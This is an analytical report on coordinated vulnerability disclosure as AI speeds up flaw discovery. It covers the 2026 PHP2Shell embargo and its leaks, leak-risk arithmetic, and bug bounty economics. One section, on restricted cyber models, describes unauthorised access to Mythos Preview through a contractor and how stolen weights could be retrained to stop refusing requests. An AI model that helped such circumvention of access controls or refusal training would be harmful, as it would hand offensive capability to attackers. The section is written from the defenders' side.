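Open-source projects could also keep a security fix private until its release. For cohttp, that would have removed six days when attackers could read the fix but users could not yet get it in a release. However, fewer people can review a private change, and attackers can still compare the versions once it is released. jefftk favours very short embargoes that become shorter over time, arguing that AI can speed up defenders too.

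In 2008 Brumley and colleagues suggested sending out patches encrypted. Once most computers had the encrypted file, the vendor would broadcast a short key, and everyone could install the fix at about the same time. This would protect users from attackers who download a patch early. However, it would not help computers that were off when the vendor sent the key, and users would have to wait to install a fix they had already downloaded, even if a few attackers were using the flaw.

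Temporary measures can protect users until they get an update. A vendor might disable the affected feature, or an operator might block the traffic an attack would need. Silvanovich urged vendors to prepare such measures for every serious flaw, because defenders may not be the first to find it. Attackers learn roughly where to look when a feature is disabled, so disabling it works best when the change reaches users quickly and fully blocks the route to the flaw.

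The Cloud Security Alliance recommends more general defences, such as dividing a network into separate parts, restricting outgoing connections and requiring a second proof of identity at login. These limit what an intruder can do, even one who gets in through an unknown flaw. In the longer term, Xiao and colleagues want vendors to rewrite critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many common memory errors. Factory controllers and medical devices will benefit last, because many can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods or by their manufacturer. Keeping them off the open internet may be the only protection available on the day a fix comes out.

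## Whether a restricted circle can keep a secret

Because attackers can study a fix within hours, everyone who has to distribute or install one wants it early. An embargo makes that possible, but only while everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet. In October 2026, close to 100 organisations were preparing to repair two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, then became public two days before the planned release.

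### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, are in how PHP manages memory and recovers from errors. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure". Because one of PHP's own developers had found the flaw, no outsider was holding the team to a disclosure deadline.

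The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* credits OpenAI's Sol model with revealing the flaws. Greig (2026) noted in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif also credited another researcher with the original discovery and an exploit.

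| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of the problem |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif and OpenAI report it separately |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports further ways to attack it |
| 25 September | PHP's developers open the proposed fix for review |
| 16–17 October | Chainguard, a software supplier, hears of a PHP problem, finds it and then receives the details |
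| 17 October | Amazon records an apparent attack attempt |
| 18 October | Developers finish the main fix |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin to circulate online |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fixes, a day ahead of plan |

The circle grew to include distributors such as Debian and Red Hat. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) explains that a fix then has to pass from distributors through the ready-made software images that other companies build on. The team also helped adapt the fix to versions PHP no longer supports. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare needed time to write rules that would protect sites slow to update. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that PHP's developers did not know. OpenAI later based its five-stage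 plan on this experience.

The repair changed 390 files, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). Missing one place where the mistake occurred would have meant another release. Another release did become necessary, because an incomplete PHP2Shell fix had left one of the seven critical flaws that PHP had patched by 19 November, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

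### Several leaks in one day

On 20 October the secret came out in several places. A Hacker News user posted the two catalogue numbers to warn people who normally update PHP every four weeks. The user later apologised, saying they had not known of any embargo, but screenshots of the post spread after it came down. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after the company deleted it. Then the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws were real, writing that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET".

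None of these people seems to have wanted to help attackers. One did not know the rules, one made a mistake, and watchTowr confirmed something that was already spreading. Choosing members carefully would not necessarily have prevented any of this, because the Hacker News user was outside the circle and had heard from a contact.

Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, judged that the rumours were right about the danger but wrong about most of the details. They correctly warned that attackers needed no password and that everyone should update at once. But some gave a severity score of 10.0 when PHP's own was 9.2, and watchTowr's list of affected versions included PHP 6, which PHP's developers never released. The most repeated advice, to switch off one setting, protected only against the less prominent of the two flaws. In the write-ups he read, Daubois did not find the stopgap that the official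 advisory recommended first for the main flaw.

A partial leak can therefore leave defenders worse informed than attackers. An administrator who followed the popular advice might have felt safe for a day while still exposed, whereas an attacker only needed to learn where to look. Fake demonstrations added to the confusion. Volker Dusch, who worked with the security team, told Barnes that several exploits he checked worked only on an altered copy of PHP.

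The team announced that evening that it would release the fixes the next day. It reserved the right to release them earlier if details became public or evidence of attacks appeared (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). It could not release them immediately because distributors were still packaging them.

### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard published its fixed software more than six hours before the official release. The PHP Foundation accused it of disregarding "weeks of work by many parties", because attackers could now study the fix while other PHP users waited for it.

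*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports three reasons that Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, gave for the decision: the flaw had been easy to find, much about it was already public, and other companies in the group had confirmed attacks. Lorenc also said that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once attacks begin, and that anyone could use the fixed software, not only paying customers.

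Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that nobody had confirmed a successful exploit and that the reports described only "people probing, trying to exploit". He also said that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team, while Lorenc said he had notified the group immediately. Both accounts could be true if Lorenc told other vendors but not PHP's developers.

Barnes sided with the Foundation. He argued that if probing can end an embargo, no embargo will last, because someone is always probing. This is a good objection to Lorenc's third reason but not to his second. A video of the attack was circulating by Tuesday night, and PHP itself had said that public details would be grounds for an earlier release. The stronger case against Chainguard is about who should decide. Chainguard could protect its own users at 07:41, but it could not know whether a hundred other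 organisations were ready, and they bore most of the added risk.

Six hours can matter, since even Mythos Preview's slowest Windows exploit took less time. But the PHP repair was spread across hundreds of files, and the first publicly confirmed successful attacks on decoy servers came days later, so Chainguard's decision probably did little direct damage. It may do more harm by making maintainers reluctant to give distributors early notice in future.

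### What attackers did before and after the fix

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the fixes, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October. The Foundation's security team had found no working exploit when it released the fixes, which is compatible with these reports because an attempt can fail.

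The source of that early attempt matters more for judging the embargo. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggested that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The attempt might also have come from a defender inside the circle who was testing servers, since many organisations were checking their exposure that week. If the details were stolen, the circle had failed three days before anybody noticed. If the attacker found the flaw independently, a smaller circle would not have helped.

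Rediscovery is a serious possibility. Calif and OpenAI both found the problem, and Lorenc said that Chainguard did too, on the night of 16 October, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. One of the original researchers had told the company only that something was coming in PHP. Lorenc was defending his decision when he said this, so he had a reason to stress how easy the search was. But if he is right, the name of the affected program was enough for Chainguard to find the flaw, and even a routine notice telling administrators to expect a critical update could start a race to find it.

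Reports also differed over what happened after the release, partly because they counted different things. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes requests that looked like exploits, sent to decoys that nobody could break into. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* collects figures from several sources, including a Delft laboratory and Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) separates attempts from successful attacks on its deliberately vulnerable servers. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) is the clearest report of real victims and attributes the attacks to China-linked hackers.

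| Source | What it recorded | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OffSeq | First exploit-like request about 16 hours before the fix; nine source addresses in 48 hours | Attempts on decoys |
| Delft laboratory | More than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses by 26 October | Attempts, mostly on decoys |
| Karimi | 35 successful attacks by 26 October | Successes on decoys set up to favour the attacker |
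| GreyNoise | 209,276 attempts and two successes by 28 October | Attempts and successes on decoys |
| Corvin | 24 compromised firewalls, with targets in four countries | Reported break-ins at real organisations |

Attackers were clearly trying on a large scale, but there is little sign that many attempts succeeded. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that an attack on a European government agency had involved PHP2Shell, because it could not confirm how the intruders got in. Many attempts may have reached servers that were not vulnerable, so the GreyNoise figures do not establish a success rate of one in 100,000.

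Whittaker concluded at the end of October that the embargo had largely held and had probably prevented many break-ins. It got fixes to large hosts before most attackers had a working method. But he thought defenders had been lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. The security firm Trail of Bits had built but not released an exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary production servers. If attackers had possessed that exploit on 20 October, the embargo might have prevented far fewer break-ins.

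The response was also disruptive. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, Greig reported. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The answer will depend partly on old servers. An analysis that Greig cited found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions that no longer receive normal updates.

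### How members and weeks add up

Suppose each organisation in a circle has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret in any week, independently of the others. With *n* members and *w* weeks, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^(*n* × *w*)

| Length of embargo | 50 members | 200 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5% | 18% |
| 4 weeks | 18% | 55% |
| 10 weeks | 39% | 86% |
| 26 weeks | 73% | 99% |

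Under these assumptions, the risk of a leak depends only on the number of member-weeks, so maintainers can offset the risk of a large circle by telling most members late. If ten organisations know for the first eight weeks and 200 know for the last two, the total is 480 member-weeks and the risk is 38%. That is slightly lower than the risk with 50 members throughout, and four times as many organisations can prepare.

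The 0.1% figure is invented, and the real risk of a leak varies between members. A leak is less likely from a company where five engineers know about a flaw than from one where 500 do. The risk may also rise near the release, when each member has to involve more of its own staff.

Whether to add a member to the circle depends on how many users that member protects. Suppose a million servers have the flaw, and a leak would expose all of them until the planned release. A hosting company runs 10,000 of them. With a week's notice, it can update its servers on release day instead of three days later, which saves 30,000 server-days of exposure.

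Telling the company adds a 0.1% chance of a leak, which would come 3.5 days before the release on average. The expected loss is 0.1% of 3.5 million server-days, or 3,500, so the company should join. A host with 500 servers would save 1,500 server-days, which is less than the expected loss, so it should wait for the public release.

If the large host learned of the flaw ten weeks ahead, the chance of a leak would be about 1%, and the average leak would come 35 days early. The expected harm would rise to about 350,000 server-days, far more than the 30,000 saved. Ten times as much notice would cause a hundred times the expected harm, because a leak would be more likely and would expose users for longer.

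A leak does much less harm if the fix is already finished. If maintainers can release it within a day of any leak, the million servers are exposed for at most one day, and even ten weeks' notice adds only about 10,000 server-days of expected exposure. PHP was close to this position in October. Its developers finished the main fix two days before the leak and released it 23 hours after the catalogue numbers began to circulate. A leak in early September would have come before they had opened the proposed fix for review.

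### The early end of the Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws for which Project Zero made an exception to its deadline, also became public six days early. Project Zero reported Spectre to chipmakers in June 2017, and the industry planned to announce both flaws on 9 January 2018. Linux developers had to make large, urgent changes to the kernel in public, and outsiders worked out that a serious processor flaw was the reason. The Register reported this on 2 January, and the companies published the details the next day.

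The Spectre secret got out through the repair, and PHP's got out because people talked. Both embargoes ended close to the planned date, when much of the work was done. Spectre's lasted about seven months, roughly three times as long as PHP's, which suggests that a restricted circle can sometimes keep a secret for a long time. But two famous embargoes are a poor basis for estimating how often embargoes fail.

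The earlier case also shows the harm of leaving people out. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, before the news broke. Smaller cloud companies could not start preparing until the public found out. Excluding them kept them from leaking the secret, but their customers waited longer for protection.

### Restricted models and stolen accounts

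A developer that restricts a model is protecting access to it rather than a secret. Anyone could know in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview existed and roughly what it could do, but repeating this didn't let anyone use it. An outsider needs a working account or a copy of the model.

In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating. The reported breach involved use of the hosted model, not theft of its files. It is a warning that the circle includes each member's contractors and the developer's own, as well as the companies on a published list. Even at Anthropic's Red Team limit of 75 users each, 200 organisations would have 15,000 users.

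Suppose each member's account has the same invented 0.1% chance of being stolen each week. With 200 members, some unauthorised use within half a year is almost certain. With 2,000 members, about the number OpenAI had approved by September, the developer should expect two new cases a week. But it can close each stolen account. If it takes a month to notice each case, about nine intruders will have access at any time. If it takes a day, there will usually be none. For a hosted model, faster detection can therefore reduce unauthorised access as much as a smaller circle can.

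Even a few hours of access might be enough for a thief to find new flaws, since members often use restricted models with fewer safeguards. A thief might also steal a member's list of unfixed flaws that the model has already found. Attackers could use such a list without further help from AI, as they used stolen government exploits in 2017. Developers and members should protect these findings at least as carefully as the accounts, and give each person only the flaws they have to fix.

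Theft of the model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned, would be much worse. The thief could run the model without any of the developer's controls and train it to stop refusing requests. The effect would resemble an open-weight release to a single group, which could use the model privately, sell it or publish it. Running the model requires expensive hardware, so a government or a rich criminal group would benefit first.

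Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so adding hospitals or independent researchers to the circle hardly raises the risk of weight theft. That risk depends mainly on how many employees, contractors and data centres have access to the weights. A developer worried about theft should restrict that access first, and the worry is a weak reason for refusing a water company an account.

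### How large a circle, and for how long

For a single flaw, the arithmetic supports keeping the circle small while maintainers work on the repair, then widening it for a few days or weeks before release. Members added late should be those that protect many other people or need unusually long to prepare. Every member needs to know the release date, who may change it and what evidence would justify a change. PHP's notice of 20 October publicly listed such conditions, but by then the leak had begun and Chainguard was about to apply its own conditions.

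Maintainers can also reduce the damage from a leak by testing an emergency release before they widen the circle. If the secret leaks when only half the distributors are ready, someone still has to decide whether those distributors should protect their users immediately or wait for the rest. It is easier to agree on this beforehand than after a leak.

The circle with access to a hosted model can be much larger, provided that the developer can quickly recognise and close a stolen account. The arrival of comparable models elsewhere limits how long the restriction is useful more than gossip does. Weight theft could end the defenders' head start sooner, and a government that stole a model would have every reason to hide the theft. Defenders who put off urgent repairs until the expected date of the next open-weight release would then be months too late without knowing it.

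## Who pays for finding and fixing flaws

Close to 100 organisations prepared for the PHP release in October 2026. But the PHP Foundation, which funds most of the security work on the language, has one full-time employee, executive director Elizabeth Barron. According to Открытые системы's *PHP Foundation* (2026), 14 part-time contractors and an unpaid board do the rest of the work, and all the money comes from donations and grants. The Kathmandu Post's *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026) reported that AI had both helped and burdened the foundation.

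Companies that rely on open-source code have often paid people to find its flaws, and less often to fix them. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that several software companies support, spent 80% of its payouts on discoveries and 20% on repairs. That split was reasonable when finding a flaw took rare skill. AI models have made flaws much easier to find, but maintainers still have to spend time checking and fixing them.

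### What a bug bounty buys

A company that runs a bug bounty publishes a list of products and a scale of rewards, and usually pays the first person to report each real flaw. Because it pays only for results, it can have thousands of people examine its software without hiring them. It may also learn about a flaw before a criminal or a government buys it. A researcher who is thanked and paid, rather than threatened with legal action, is more likely to report the next flaw.

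When Mozilla started paying people who found flaws in Firefox, its staff argued over why it should pay them and not the volunteers who fixed bugs for free. One answer, according to Decipher's *Lawyers bugs and money when bug bounties went boom*, was that flaws already had a black market, but people generally didn't pay for unsolicited fixes.

Other buyers can pay far more than a bounty. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that the broker Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million for a way to break into Chrome. But the broker wants a reliable exploit, which may combine several flaws, and wants the seller to keep it secret for as long as it works, while a bounty often pays for a description of one flaw. Criminals tend to pay less than brokers. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found underground prices between $150 and $8,000, equal to or above those in comparable legitimate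 markets. It also found that high prices discouraged criminals from using an exploit on a large scale, which is a reason to worry about models that make exploits cheap.

Katie Moussouris, then chief policy officer of the bounty company HackerOne, explained in the company's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* that software makers need not match the highest offers for flaws, because many hackers care about more than money and people who sell exploits for attack can't talk about their work. Software makers also have to limit what they pay. If they openly paid six figures for each flaw, their own developers and testers could earn more by resigning to hunt for bugs, and nobody would be left to fix them.

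Moussouris and researchers at MIT simulated the market to look for other ways to help defenders find the flaws that attackers had already stockpiled. In the simulation, adding more searchers helped, especially with newer software, but giving defenders better tools helped more. Facebook funded the work and HackerOne sells bounty services, though the conclusion does little to promote HackerOne's main product. The finding is an early argument for giving defenders cyber-capable models, which are tools of this kind.

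### What companies got for their money

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the best-known cost study, examined three years of payments by the makers of Chrome and Firefox.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

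Firefox paid a fixed sum, while Chrome usually paid little but occasionally a lot. For about the same money, Chrome got more than twice as many reports. The different payment schemes may have contributed, but the two browsers also differed in design and popularity.

Finifter and colleagues calculated that either programme cost about as much as one engineer on a browser security team. They assumed that such an engineer cost about $150,000 a year, including overheads, and would have to find roughly 130 flaws a year to match Chrome's price per flaw. Network Computing summarised the result by saying that a programme was 2 to 100 times more cost-effective than hiring. However, the comparison used the daily cost of rewards and left out the hours staff spent reading reports, which is the cost that has since grown most.

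A typical recipient in either programme had earned only one reward. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), a study of 35 public programmes on HackerOne, offers an explanation. Each person finds the flaws in a piece of software that their particular skills and habits can reveal, and then has trouble finding more.

As a researcher found more flaws in one programme, the total reward grew roughly as *k*^1.40, where *k* is the number of flaws found, but the probability of finding that many fell as *k*^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as *k*^−0.45, so at the tenth flaw it is about 35% of its value at the first. For a researcher who moved between programmes, the expected payoff rose slowly.

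Programmes therefore become less attractive to researchers as they age. Maillart and colleagues fitted a curve on which a programme produces about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. New programmes also draw researchers away from existing ones. Programmes with ten times as many researchers found about 12.6 times as many flaws, though this may be partly because software with many flaws attracts more researchers. Maillart and colleagues advised companies to keep recruiting newcomers and to direct researchers' attention to major updates, where the code is new to everyone.

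A crowd is useful because its members differ, so one whose members all use the same AI model may find much less.

*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012) examines whether paying for flaws reduces attacks. It uses two years of security alerts to compare flaws that researchers disclosed through paid markets with flaws disclosed in other ways. Attackers were less likely to exploit the flaws from the markets, attacks on them spread less widely, and there were fewer attempts. The buyers passed the flaws privately to vendors, so the benefit may come from coordinated disclosure as much as from the payment. The finding of fewer attempts is the least certain, because a later study by Mitra and Ransbotham found that the method of disclosure made little difference to the total number of attacks.

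### Cheap reports and expensive checks

A bug bounty hunter who cares only about money will send a report whenever the reward, multiplied by the chance that the report is valid, exceeds the cost of writing it. If the reward is $500 and a report takes a day's work worth $400, the report is worth sending only if its chance of being valid is above 80%. If a model writes the report for $5, any chance above 1% is enough.

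The maintainers' costs don't fall in the same way. If checking a report takes $150 of somebody's time and a share *p* of reports are valid, each real flaw costs them

$500 + $150 / *p*

| Share of reports that are valid | Cost of each real flaw |
|---|---|
| 50% | $800 |
| 15% | $1,500 |
| 5% | $3,500 |
| 1% | $15,500 |

The 15% and 5% rows roughly match what happened at curl, the data-transfer tool. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that more than 15% of reports to its bounty used to be real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. According to LWN, he tried several remedies. A form asked people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming discouraged some people, but not enough. Curl ended the bounty in January 2026.

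Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, as *curl Removes Bug Bounties* noted, so he wasn't rejecting AI. Without a reward, people who send bad reports hoping for payment have little reason to continue, while people who want curl to be secure can still report what they find.

Other programmes had the same problem. Bugcrowd received more than four times its usual number of submissions over three weeks in March, most of them wrong or of poor quality, and the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Google froze part of its open-source bounty in October for the same reason.

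The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking submissions for a different reason. HackerOne said AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster and in more places, which had changed the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them (Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, had depended on that fund since 2016 and had to suspend its own rewards (Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

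AI-assisted reports have since improved, though unevenly. curl started to get much better ones in about March, two months after it ended the bounty. In November, 41 of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner were real, though mostly minor. But between 1 July and 21 October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026). These figures count different things, and not all of PHP's reports came from AI, but they suggest that quality depends heavily on who runs the model and whether anyone checks its output.

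Better reports take less time to check but create more repair work. A project that gets 1,000 reports has 50 flaws to fix if 5% are valid and 900 if 90% are. Volunteers who were spending their evenings on invalid reports will spend them on real flaws instead, and they still won't have enough time.

### Moving the money towards repairs

A bounty program could withhold most of the reward until the maintainers accept a fix, then split it between the finder and whoever made the fix. This would encourage finders to send a tested patch and a clear demonstration of the problem. But a maintainer who is paid for each repaired flaw profits from careless code. A regular salary avoids that problem and also pays for work that prevents flaws, such as replacing old components. *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, a study from the Sovereign Tech Agency, the German public body that funds open-source software, recommends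 investing in maintenance as a whole and summarizes its advice on bounties as "Bounty Last, not First".

Finders could also bear more of the cost of checking reports. Suppose a hunter in the earlier example had to leave a $50 deposit, which the project would keep if the report was invalid. A report that costs $5 to produce would then be worth sending only if it had at least a 10% chance of being valid, instead of 1%. But a deposit would also deter honest beginners and people in poorer countries, and a project might wrongly reject a good report and keep the deposit. Requiring a test that reproduces the flaw would filter out many bad reports without asking anyone for money.

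AI developers could enforce such a rule more easily than curl could. Stenberg's bans failed because people could return under another name, but OpenAI and Anthropic check the identity of the people who get their strongest cyber models. The companies could require users to reproduce each finding, look for duplicates and, where possible, offer a tested fix before contacting a volunteer project. Users who repeatedly sent worthless reports could lose access. Honest mistakes shouldn't count against anyone, so maintainers would need to tell the developer about patterns rather than single errors.

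Anthropic already pays outside firms to check many of its own findings. A Glasswing partner or Daybreak user who sends unchecked results to a small project leaves the checking to people who never agreed to do it.

### Twenty-five dollars of access for each dollar of donations

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. Of the donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

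The ratio exaggerates the imbalance somewhat. Credits cost Anthropic less than their listed price if it sells access at a profit, and partners can use them to write and test fixes as well as to find flaws. Many partners also have their own engineers, and Apple, for example, doesn't need a grant to repair its operating system. The donations were for open-source maintainers, whose workload Glasswing was about to increase.

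In early November, 4,458 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still waiting for a fix. If each takes three working days to understand, repair, test and release, those maintainers need about 61 years of one engineer's work, which would cost roughly $9 million at $150,000 a year. This is more than twice what Anthropic donated and less than a tenth of the credits. Leaving out the flaws that don't deserve a repair would lower the figure, and adapting fixes to older versions would raise it. Engineers also need time to learn a 20-year-old library, so the money is most useful before the reports arrive.

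In March, seven technology firms had already announced $12.5 million in grants, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF were to manage. *Big tech funds rescue for overwhelmed open source maintainers* (2026) reported that the money would support tools and systems for sorting reports, and that experts doubted money alone would solve the problem. As an example of what such grants can achieve, the OpenJS Foundation (2026) reports that its security team, with support from Alpha-Omega, coordinated two major Node.js releases between December 2025 and March 2026 that dealt with 17 catalogued flaws.

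AI developers' larger commitments since then have mostly funded access to their models. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source developers consists of usage credits, and OpenAI's $1 billion commitment subsidises the use of its models. This helps, particularly when a hospital couldn't otherwise afford the model. But volunteers often need to take a day off from a paid job to repair a flaw, and credits don't cover their lost wages.

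### Why the users of free software underpay

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same free library, and flaws in it cost each of them $10,000 a year. Spending $500,000 on maintenance would halve those losses, saving the companies $5 million in total. But any one company would save only $5,000, so none will pay for the work alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. If every company contributed $500, each would save ten times that amount.

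DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024) described an emerging consensus that the free-rider problem leaves open-source maintainers overburdened and underpaid. More funding is the obvious remedy, so the study tested whether better-funded projects are more secure. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) examined projects that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency and an OpenSSF fund had supported, and concluded that neither cybersecurity nor the projects' long-term survival could fully explain why they were chosen.

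After the PHP flaws became public, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, made a widely shared appeal for more support. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) wrote that PHP depended on a few volunteers working in their free time, and that corporations should contribute both money and people. The PHP Foundation gives a slightly different account, in which a small group of funded developers does most of the security work and volunteers help. Under either account, people matter as much as money, because a company that lends an experienced engineer also provides someone who can review fixes.

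EFF addressed its appeal to companies and did not propose an amount or a way to collect it. The PHP Foundation also asked governments and public institutions to contribute. The case for public money is that open-source code is like a road, which everyone uses but no single user has enough reason to maintain. *Securing Open-Source Software* makes this comparison and cites Germany's fund for supporting projects before they fail. A government can solve the problem in the example by taxing all 1,000 companies. It should not ask for early notice of unfixed flaws in return, because maintainers would then have reason to suspect that its spies want the flaws.

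AI developers can make paying into a maintenance fund a condition of access to a model that companies badly want, though they can't tax the users of a library. If the 2,000 organisations and workspaces that OpenAI had approved by September paid an average of $10,000 a year, the fund would raise $20 million, five times Glasswing's donations. Large companies could pay more so that a water utility or an independent researcher paid nothing. The maintainers, not the AI developer, should decide how to spend the money, because they know which repairs need a person and which need a better tool.

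### The people a bounty still reaches

Closing bounties also harms people, mostly independent researchers. The people running a vetting programme have to guess in advance who will do good work. A bounty is paid for a real flaw whatever the finder's reputation, so an unknown student can earn one. If companies close their bounties while AI developers restrict their best models, that student loses both the income and the tools.

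Maillart and colleagues' results support continuing to let outsiders sell the flaws they find to the software's maker. New people found flaws that earlier searchers had missed, and no individual could find most of the flaws in a program. A few hundred vetted organisations using the same model may therefore miss flaws that an outsider with unusual experience would notice. An outsider who finds a serious flaw and can't sell it to the maker may also look for another buyer.

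These arguments are much stronger for Google or Microsoft, which can pay staff to check reports, than for a volunteer project like curl. The users of a volunteer project would do better to fund a maintainer first and add a bounty when somebody has time to read the reports. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* recommends paying outside researchers more for the types of flaws that attackers are likely to exploit, which would also discourage people from submitting thousands of trivial ones.

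Bounty records could also help AI companies decide who gets access to restricted models. A researcher with ten confirmed reports has shown both skill and a willingness to report flaws to the software's maker, which an identity check can't establish. Anthropic already accepts applications from bounty hunters. If it and OpenAI gave more weight to a record of accepted reports and fixes, an unknown researcher could earn access to stronger models by first finding flaws with the models available to everyone.
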